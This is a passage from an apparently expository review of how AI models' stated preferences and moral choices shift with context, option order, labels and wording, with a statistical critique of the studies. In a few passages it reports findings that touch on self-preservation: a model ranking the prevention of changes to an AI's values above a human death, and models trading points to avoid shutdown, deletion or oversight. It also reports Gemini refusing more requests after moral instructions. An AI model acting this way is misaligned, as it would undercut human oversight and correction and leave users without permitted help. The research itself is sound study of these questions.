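Models can also behave differently when they have to act. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in the role of the androids in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one scene, an android can obtain information that would help protect humans, but only by shooting another android. The models faced this choice as a short text and again inside the game's story, with screenshots, dialogue and a memory of earlier events.

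Nine of the 12 models changed significantly, by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). GPT-4.1 mini shot the android every time in the text and never in the game. In the game, ten models never shot, and only two small Mistral models ever did. OpenAI's o3 shows the change in stages:

| What o3 received | Shot the android |
|---|---|
| Short text | 87% |
| Text and dialogue | 64% |
| Text and images | 40% |
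| Text, dialogue and images | 18% |
| The full game scene | 0% |

This is more than a framing effect, because dialogue and pictures can give a chooser reasons to believe that the other android matters or that the person offering the deal can't be trusted. When the researchers only rewrote the prompts in the third person, 13 of 35 comparisons changed significantly, in directions that varied by model. They didn't give people the short and full versions, so we don't know whether players would also have become more reluctant to shoot.

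### One game told as many stories

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used these payoffs, with your own listed first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

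Defecting earns you more whatever the other player does, but if you both defect, you both do worse than if you had both cooperated.

The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B turn this game into stories without printing the payoffs. The stories varied in topic, in whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral, and in whether the world was real or imaginary. There were 100 for each combination. In one, the heads of Apple and Google choose a strategy for smart-home devices, and in another, two rulers compete for crystal caves on a distant planet. Three models then chose for one of the players, at temperature 0:

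| Stories | Llama 3.3 70B cooperates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates | GPT-4o cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Sport | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Allies, all topics | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| Neutral players, all topics | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| Real world, all topics | 47% | 53% | 59% |
| Imaginary world, all topics | 48% | 57% | 59% |

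Whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one made little difference on average, but a large one in some cases. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary.

Some of these differences could be reasonable. A player who cares about an ally's success has a reason to cooperate that doesn't apply to an enemy. A purely imaginary setting gives no such reason if the payoffs really are the same.

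The published samples suggest that the incentives sometimes differ between stories. In a story about the Roman and Persian empires, both sides get "moderate growth" whether they both build armies or both invest in their economies, so there is no clear gain from cooperating. Another story, about two prime ministers, leaves out what the one who defects would gain. Some of the variation between topics may therefore come from these differences in incentives, which ought to affect the choice.

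Robinson and Burden cite earlier experiments in which framing also changed how people played the prisoner's dilemma. But they didn't test their own stories on people, so we don't know whether the models' cooperation varied more than people's would.

### A preference inside a news article or a vlog

In the prisoner's dilemma stories, the model always chose for a character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead asked for preferences during a writing task. They gave five models the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script and a neutral version with only the question. They named the task in one line before the options, and in another line after them told the model to reason within the task before choosing A or B. The five models, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama,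 made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were more factual (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts produced different choices. The choices differed in 37% of 300 comparisons. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the more factual traits.

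To see whether ordinary rewording has the same effect, they ran further tests on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the 5% significance level, about 5% of comparisons would show a difference by chance alone, so temperature had no detectable effect overall. Context clearly mattered more than rewording for this model, although the rewording figure is rough because it comes from only 30 comparisons. These percentages show how often differences were detectable, not how large they were.

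On matters of taste, all five models favoured richer countries (the "Global North") more than their average in the neutral version and less in the vlog. A researcher who uses only the neutral version therefore won't measure a model's average preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, 14 of them about democracy or life expectancy.

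The other experiment measured how much the models valued 50 outcomes, including saved lives, money, rescued animals and an AI's avoiding shutdown. The researchers fitted each outcome with an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, which in a standard model of this kind give

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. They set the value of "no change" to zero, so dividing one outcome's value by another's gives an exchange rate. If preventing a death has a value of 3 and receiving $1 million has a value of 1, the rate is 3. If another context makes those values 2.4 and 2, the rate falls to 1.2.

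The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, while a typical pair of contexts differed by a factor of 1.55. Some changes affected choices that safety researchers care about. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and none in the other three contexts.

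Life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is making a vlog, so a shift in the model's answers about it is hard to defend. On matters of taste, a model might reasonably choose what suits the audience, just as a person writing a travel vlog might pick a less obvious country. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model thinks the user wants. They also didn't test people, and human writers might make different choices in a school essay and a Reddit post too.

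### Trolley problems with a moral instruction

An instruction to follow a particular ethical theory is different because it should change the choice. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, both with each of nine such instructions and without any. It compared the answers with votes from a public website, roughly 7 to 15 million per dilemma. The last column below uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

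| Instruction | Pulled the lever | Distance from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 0.73 |
| Altruism | 76% | 0.72 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 0.68 |
| None | 66% | 0.76 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 63% | 0.77 |
| Egoism | 61% | 0.76 |
| Safety first | 44% | 0.75 |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 0.74 |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 0.78 |

The instructions strongly affected choices in some dilemmas. Models told to be loyal to family saved a best friend over five strangers 81% of the time, compared with 13% for those told to be fair. The average across dilemmas is harder to interpret, because pulling the lever kills someone in one dilemma and destroys the *Mona Lisa* in another.

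Distance from the human votes changed surprisingly little. The instruction to be loyal to family cut the rate of pulling the lever by more than half, yet the distance rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. This measure can't show whether the models followed the instructions as people would, because the voters never received them. A model that perfectly imitated a person devoted to family might well move away from the public's votes.

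The data also has problems. Several dilemmas, as printed in the paper, don't explain what pulling the lever would do. The paper's table has 38% of people pulling the lever for self-sacrifice, while its text puts public support at 82%. The small differences in distance are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' recommendation of fairness, altruism and virtue ethics as the best instructions.

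Newer models also respond to moral instructions, some more than others. Philosophy Bench (2026), by Benedict Brady, has 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a doctor bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when the system prompt favoured either duties or outcomes. In every model family, instructions about duties had a stronger effect than instructions about outcomes. In the trolley problems, by contrast, the instruction about duties barely changed the average, while the one about outcomes raised it by 16 points. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the difference doesn't show that newer models have become more responsive to instructions about duties.

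Philosophy Bench compares models with one another, not with people given the same instructions. A large shift can simply mean that a model follows instructions, but Gemini also refused more requests after either kind of moral instruction. The added refusals are harder to justify when the instruction is to focus on outcomes, since refusing can lead to a worse outcome.

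## Option order, labels and wording

Listing "keep the bakery" before "sell it" can change a model's choice even when Ines, her story and her instructions stay the same. This is an option-order effect, a change in choice share caused only by an option's position in the list. The letters used to label the options, the words "yes" and "no", and the range of options can also affect the answer.

Suppose two models answer the bakery question many times in each order:

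| | Sells when "sell" comes first | Sells when "sell" comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model one | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model two | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Both models sell 60% of the time on average across the two orders, but only model one's share stays stable when the order changes. A study that always listed selling first would find that model two sells every time, while a study that always listed it second would find that it sells 20% of the time. To detect this problem, a researcher has to compare the shares from the two orders. Repeating the question in the same order or averaging over both orders wouldn't reveal it.

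### Position or letter?

In most multiple-choice questions the first option is also option A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, whether A was heat, electrical, solar or light. When A was one of the three wrong answers, heat still received 32 to 44% of the probability, so the content had some influence, but less than the option's label or position.

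To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, researchers have to move the letters without moving the options. According to *GYROval* (2026), the letter has mattered more than the position in such tests, though researchers still disagree about which options benefit.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) describes how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models' response biases in surveys with people's. Röttger and colleagues questioned the forced-choice format because users rarely ask a model for its opinion in a multiple-choice questionnaire. They found that a model's answer to "Do you support X?" could differ from its answer to a question about how to handle a situation in which X happens.

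The effect of option order varies a lot among more recent models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), an option gained only 2.1 percentage points on average from being listed first, and 83% of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 runs. But GPT-5 mini leaned 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its view openly, and 23.3 points towards the last one in yes-no questions. In the life-story experiment, the direction of GPT-5.4's order effect also depended on whether the model reasoned first.

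Order effects persist when models play personas. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length. The shift went the same way in every demographic group, so it probably distorts the overall level of the answers more than the differences between groups. Some results hardly change. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI distorts people's messages, reversing the answer options moved one summary measure from 0.570 to 0.584.

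### What a "no" is made of

Besides showing omission bias, the models that Cheung and colleagues tested tended to answer "no" whatever the question. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. In the dilemmas based on Reddit posts, reversing the question in this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by averages of 9.8 to 33.7 points. Dolan reports that among the three versions of Llama 3.1, only the chatbot showed this yes-no bias.

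A "no" combines a verdict on the proposal, a particular word and usually a position, because most such questions end in "yes or no". Huang separated these by putting 20 dilemmas to ten models in many equivalent forms. For the bakery, the basic set would be:

| Question | Answers offered | Answer that favours selling |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of selling? | yes or no | yes |
| Do you approve of selling? | no or yes | yes |
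| Do you oppose selling? | yes or no | no |
| Do you oppose selling? | no or yes | no |

A model with a consistent preference should favour selling equally often in all four versions. For each order of the answers, Huang calculated a gap: the share of runs that favoured an option when "yes" expressed it, minus the share when "no" did. A negative gap means the model leaned towards "no". The average of the two gaps is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position.

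Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest gap, −0.91 when "yes" came first. In other words, it favoured the same option 91 percentage points less often when it had to say "yes" to do so. The published figures imply a gap of −0.49 when "no" came first, which gives

word effect = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position effect = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21.

The word effect could still include a preference for approving or rejecting the proposal, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative answer. Huang therefore had models answer with letters (such as "A" for yes and "B" for no) and independently varied the question, the meaning of the letters and the order of the letters. If a model still favours whichever letter means yes, it is favouring approval and not a word or a position. For Sonnet 4.5 this effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The model's bias was therefore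 towards the word "no" and the end of the list, not towards rejecting proposals.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. The models' numerical ratings also suggest that their moral judgements were steadier than their yes-no answers. Across equivalent rating questions, a model's preference between two options typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This explanation doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no gap on the yes-no questions (−0.08), but it leaned towards affirming the proposal by 0.42 when it answered with letters. Perhaps a pull towards the word "no" had cancelled out this lean on the yes-no questions. An evaluator who only reversed the question would have concluded that Luna was unbiased. But when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing one verb, the lean fell to between 0.07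 and 0.13, which could be due to chance.

Reasoning reduced the largest gaps, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which fell by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place.

Huang didn't test the four models from the earlier study, so these results can't show what caused the bias in those models. They do show that a tendency to say "no" is weak evidence of a cautious moral outlook. A chatbot's advice on a yes-no question is just as unreliable whichever part of the format causes the bias.

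### Close decisions move most

Huang found the largest effects in dilemmas where a model's own ratings put the two options almost level. A logistic curve describes the pattern:

probability of choosing an option = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *θ* is the model's preference for the option according to its ratings, *m* is the push from the answer format and *s* is how gradually a preference turns into a choice. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model has no preference (*θ* = 0), it chooses the option 73% of the time when the format favours it and 27% when the format works against it. If it has a strong preference (*θ* = 0.8), the shares are 99% and 95%.

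The format has the most influence on a model's choices in dilemmas with good reasons on both sides, which are the ones that interest researchers most. A model can therefore appear robust just because researchers tested it on easy dilemmas.

### Repeating a Moral Machine study with balanced data

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models up to 50,000 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, each with options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Most of the models appeared to share people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

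When Oh and Demberg repeated the study, they found that the program that wrote the dilemmas hadn't spread the attributes evenly between the cases. For example, when the number of people varied, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour larger groups, with an AMCE (the change in choice probability that Moral Machine studies report) of about 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

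They then wrote a balanced set of dilemmas, in which each attribute was equally likely to appear in Case 1 or Case 2. Two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of these dilemmas, and many of their preferences were close to zero. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had clearer preferences, but these differed substantially from those in the original study.

Oh and Demberg also reworded the balanced dilemmas for four open models. The table shows how often two of them changed their choice:

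| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels but leave the scenarios in place | 10% | 37% |
| Swap the scenarios but leave the labels in place | 78% | 19% |
| Replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" | 38% | 20% |
| Ask which case is better "for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 11% | 14% |

Mistral seems to prefer a particular position. It mostly changed its choice when the scenarios traded places, and rarely when the labels swapped. Oh and Demberg say that it prefers a particular label, but a model that followed a label would change its choice whenever the labels swapped.

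Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma only 13% of the time. This is a very strict test. If each of 15 rewordings independently changed 20% of answers, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, of dilemmas would get the same answer in every version. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The open models also did well when one case killed people and the other spared them, so the inconsistency doesn't come from failing to follow the instructions.

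Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Their evidence is strong for the small models but doesn't fully support that conclusion for the larger ones. They didn't reword the prompts for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they found some broad preferences in Llama 3.1 70B that were fairly stable.

### An average that matches none of its parts

Newer models are also sensitive to option order in moral comparisons. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or one that causes physical harm. They tried to rank seven kinds of violation from the answers. Such a ranking is possible only if a model's choices are transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C.

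Each model answered six sets of comparisons in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed either the ranking or the contradictory answers that prevented a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When the researchers averaged over all sets and orders, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, which is also how most people in an earlier study had ranked them. But the average rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match their rankings in any individual set.

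The count of 26 may overstate the problem because it treats a swap of two adjacent items the same as a complete reversal. The models also answered without reasoning. Still, comparing the models with people only on the averages would not have revealed the instability.

Details with no moral content can have large effects too. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, from the newsletter aithos, reports that changes in wording and formatting shifted how often Llama 3.3 70B chose an option in one scenario by as much as 88.7 percentage points. One detail that mattered was the name of the company in the story.

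### Adding a compromise

Ines might agree to sell if the hotel group employs her two workers until they retire. A question that offers only "sell" and "keep" rules out that answer.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. People wrote the added options for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. Five people answered each dilemma, and so did 15 models, with the options shuffled and the question worded in five ways. The last row below is the average weighted by the number of dilemmas.

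| Who wrote the added options | People who chose one | Models that chose one |
|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| All 307 dilemmas | 61% | 60% |

Overall, people and models chose the added options almost equally often. But models chose the human-written options much less often than people did, and the GPT-5-written options much more often. Models from other developers showed nearly the same jump as GPT-5, so GPT-5 favouring its own writing can't fully explain it. The models may all tend to choose options written in a model's style. Choi and colleagues caution that the human-written and GPT-5-written options come from different dilemmas, which could also explain some of the difference, although people chose both kinds at similar rates.

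The models' choices also matched people's only loosely across dilemmas. The models chose an added option about two-thirds of the time where most people preferred one, and half the time where people preferred one of the original two. The prompt may have encouraged the models to choose added options by emphasizing ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict.

The result casts doubt on two-option questions in general when the respondents are people. If about 60% of them abandon both original options when they can, a 60/40 split between those options is weak evidence of what they would choose if they could propose something else.

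### Declining to choose and answering freely

In Takemoto's study, Llama 2 gave no clear choice in about 20% of dilemmas, and the analysis excluded those responses. Such exclusions can change a choice share considerably. Suppose a model declines to answer in 20 of 100 runs and chooses to sell the bakery in 48 of the other 80. The share for selling is 60% of valid answers but 48% of all runs. If the researcher had also made the model choose in the 20 runs where it declined, the share could have been anything from 48% to 68%.

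Some researchers press models for an answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model said it had no moral preferences, the researchers sent a follow-up telling it to choose an option. Oh and Demberg tried to prevent refusals such as "I cannot choose" by telling models never to start a response with "I". With this instruction and the labels (A) and (B), Llama 2 chose (B) every time it gave a valid answer, so the extra answers the instruction produced were not evidence of a preference.

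Offering "unknown" as an option avoids forcing the model to pick an answer, but the position of that option also affects its responses. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time elsewhere. The overall difference is small, but changing only the position made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

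Models can also answer in their own words. Huang asked them to say what they would do, without yes, no or option letters, and had other models classify the responses. In 97.5% of about 23,000 responses, the model committed to one course of action. Classifiers from two developers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the results typically correlated at 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings. Free answers can therefore be clear, at least when models are asked for a decision.

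Some findings hold when the question format changes. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judged people's character from their faces in two-option questions, and that the bias also appeared on nine-point scales.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Averaging results over every order of the options cancels out a model's preference for a position. Four options have 24 possible orders, so researchers often use only a few or shuffle at random. *GYROval* describes reordering as the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface, though Huang's free-text results suggest another. But a model that always picks the second of two options will average 50% for each, just like one that is undecided. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that on questions with a correct answer, averaging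 can also make a model more consistent by settling it on the same wrong option.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters or symbols removes the bias toward those words but can introduce a bias toward one of the new labels, so researchers also need to swap which label means "yes" and which means "no". Even then, a model may still prefer to affirm whatever the question proposes.

Testing several paraphrases of a question shows how much a share depends on the wording. The result also depends on the choice of paraphrases, since five similar ones will make a model look steadier than five varied ones. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, as the two wordings of the button question arguably did, a different answer may be reasonable.

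Giving the model an option to decline keeps researchers from recording a preference it didn't express, provided they count those answers and vary the option's position. Declining doesn't show whether the options were evenly balanced or the model's training discourages such choices. Free answers avoid the labels, but they need a classifier, which can make mistakes, and they can still depend on the order in which the question describes the options, as GPT-5 mini's did.

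Reporting the share for each order and wording reveals these biases, which an average could hide, but does not correct them. A reader who sees 100% and 20% for model two knows that its choice depends on the order. The reader still doesn't know what the model would do with an email from the hotel group, which comes with no list of options.

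## Whether a percentage shows what a model is disposed to do

Suppose a model sells Ines's bakery in 700 of 1,000 runs. A researcher might conclude that it tends to favour selling, and that it would probably accept the hotel group's offer if it managed her email. This is a claim about a disposition, a tendency to choose in a certain way that holds across wordings and settings and predicts behaviour. To get there from the 70%, the researcher needs four premises:

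- Sampling: the runs vary in the ways the conclusion covers, such as the wording of the question, and not only in the model's random draws.
- Stability: the model still favours selling when someone rewords the question.
- Coherence: the choice fits the model's other choices, for example about how much a job or a debt matters.
- Conduct: the model also sells when it can act on the decision.

The 1,000 runs are good evidence by themselves for the narrower claim that this model sells about 70% of the time when given this exact prompt at this temperature.

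### How much 1,000 runs are worth

When runs are independent, the standard error of a share *p* from *n* runs is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. For 70% of 1,000 runs, that is 1.4 percentage points. But if the researcher wants a conclusion about the bakery question in any wording, and has run ten wordings 100 times each, those runs don't count as 1,000 independent observations, because runs of the same wording resemble one another.

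Say seven of the wordings lead the model to sell in 91% of runs, and the other three in only 21%. The overall share is still 70%. The correlation between two runs of the same wording is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance:

(0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49²) / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.49, or about 0.5.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few neighbourhoods. They correct for it with the design effect:

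design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5,

where *m* is the number of runs per wording and *ρ* is the correlation. The 1,000 runs therefore count as 1,000/50.5, or about 20. The standard error rises to about 10 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

| Wordings and runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
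| 10 wordings, 100 runs each | 50.5 | 20 | 10.3 points |
| 10 wordings, 1,000 runs each | 500.5 | 20 | 10.3 points |
| 100 wordings, 10 runs each | 5.5 | 182 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 run each | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Running the same ten wordings ten times as often adds almost no information, but spreading the original 1,000 runs over more wordings adds a lot. If a model always gives the same answer to a given wording, as the Claude models did on the button question, the correlation within each wording is 1 and the 1,000 runs count as only ten independent observations.

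Some published studies use a single wording. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told the models to maximize their points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion, set at a level from 0 to 10. The researchers wrote one prompt for each kind of penalty, sent it 50 times at each level, and treated every run as a separate observation in a regression.

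For Gemini 2.5 Pro and a penalty that restricted its capabilities, this gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. If the researchers sent the same prompts again, the model's choices would almost certainly change with the level of the penalty again. The p-value is no evidence about other wordings, which matters because the published prompt contains a mistake. It describes a restriction of capabilities, but its scale runs from no shutdown to the longest shutdown imaginable, so we can't tell whether the model responded to the restriction or the shutdown.

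### A precise average of unstable answers

Testing more wordings makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce how much the answers vary between wordings. With 1,000 wordings like the ten above, the researcher would know the average to within about 3 points, but the model would still choose to sell the bakery 91% of the time under most wordings and clearly favour keeping it under the rest, where it would sell only 21% of the time. To show this variation, the researcher has to report the standard deviation between wordings (here 32 points) as well as the standard error.

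Option order, labels and context can all move a share that far. Some of the best evidence that models' preferences can still be stable comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much models value hundreds of outcomes. It repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions and different labels, and midway through a software task. The values correlated strongly across these versions.

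But the outcomes were as far apart as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. When values differ this much, their correlation can stay high even if many close choices flip. Trhlik and colleagues, for example, found a stable order of outcomes but unstable exchange rates. Ines's dilemma is a close choice, so a stable ranking of very different outcomes is only weak evidence that the model's answer will stay the same when the dilemma is reworded.

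### Do a model's choices fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a model's choices are coherent, meaning that a single scale of values predicts them well. They asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and typically asking about each pair ten times in each order. They then estimated a value for each outcome with the same kind of statistical model that Trhlik and colleagues used later.

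Larger models did better on every test of this. They had clearer preferences, and the fitted values predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

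The fitted values also predicted other kinds of choice. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the fitted values still failed to predict many of the answers.

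Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. The evidence for coherence is good, but a model could pass all these tests by consistently choosing whatever most people would call the better outcome. The researchers also found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. This similarity would fit models that have learned a widely shared ranking of outcomes, whether or not the ranking guides what they do.

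The result also depends on averaging over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as 50/50 did improve the fit for many models. But a bias towards the letter A that was strong enough to decide only close choices would produce the same pattern, so the example doesn't show that the model is expressing anything. The coherence was found in the averaged choices, so a user who asks once, in one order, may get an answer that the averages don't predict.

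Mikaelson and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion from their points game. They had 48 combinations of a model and a prompt category: five kinds of penalty, plus one prompt that offered free time for choosing 2. In 23 combinations, the level of the penalty or reward had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices. But they found meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 (10.4%). One was a gradual change and four were sharp switches at a threshold. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which matches the four switches alone.)

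The two studies tested different things:

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Mikaelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Which of two outcomes the model prefers | 1, 2 or 3 points, with a penalty or reward attached to one number |
| The instruction | State a preference | Maximize points |
| What varied | The pair of outcomes and their order | The level of the penalty or reward, from 0 to 10 |
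| What counted as coherent | One scale of values predicts most choices | Choices shift substantially and steadily as the level rises |
| Effect of an occasional inconsistent answer | Slightly worse fit | Can remove the case from the coherent group |

A model can easily pass one test and fail the other. Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations, and in 14 of those the choice share was the same at every level. A model that takes three points every time follows the prompt, and one scale of values fits its choices perfectly, but it never gives up points to avoid a penalty.

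The strict definition also excluded some models that responded to the penalty. GPT-4o's choice share moved by 90 percentage points as the restriction of its capabilities grew, but the researchers classified the trade-off as weak because the change was too irregular. A single step in the wrong direction is enough for that label. With 50 runs per level, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so chance alone could produce such a step. The 10.4% therefore understates how often the models' choices were coherent in the ordinary sense.

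A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of incoherence. The researchers added a sentence saying that this was the final round, which should give a player less reason to avoid anything that would only lower its later scores. GPT-4o instead became more likely to avoid human oversight. The level at which it turned down the three points half the time fell from 7.3 to 3.8, although oversight threatened its score no more than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed.

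For GPT-5, the effect of capability restrictions was no longer significant in the final round, which the researchers take as partial evidence that the model had been protecting its future scores. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final round used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

### Stated beliefs and later behaviour

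None of this shows what a model does when it has to act. A first step is to ask a model what a character will do, then have it play the character. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, did this with the Trust Game. The first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return.

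Researchers asked three open models from 2024 to rank groups of people, divided by attributes such as age or level of education, by how trusting they would be. The same models then played the first player in the trust game as 50 personas, and the researchers compared the predicted ranking with the ranking of the amounts sent. For the typical attribute, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. It fell to between 0.40 and 0.50 when the researchers explained the game before asking for the prediction.

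The models correctly predicted that more open personas would send more, but their predicted order for education was at least slightly opposed to the actual order in every test. When they had to predict dollar amounts, they also overestimated the effect of openness, and the share of variation they expected it to explain was off by about 55 percentage points.

These correlations are rough because each attribute has only a few levels. With two levels, such as citizen and non-citizen, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Also, the models were predicting how people behave, so a mismatch doesn't always mean a model contradicted a belief about itself.

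Next, the researchers put a belief into the role-play prompt to see whether the personas would follow it. The table shows how closely the personas' behaviour matched the belief:

| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own belief) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own belief | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A slightly altered belief | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
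| A heavily altered belief | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the Llama models of their own beliefs made their behaviour more consistent with those beliefs, but it made Gemma's behaviour less consistent. None of the models followed an altered belief closely. A researcher who wants to simulate a population in which older people are more trusting can't just say so in the prompt and assume the personas will behave that way.

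Mannekote and colleagues also had individual personas forecast how much they would send in each of several rounds against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. For most combinations of model and partner, the forecasts were less accurate for later rounds. People's forecasts might get worse too, but the study had no human players for comparison. The researchers suggest that models that reason at length could be more consistent, but they didn't test any.

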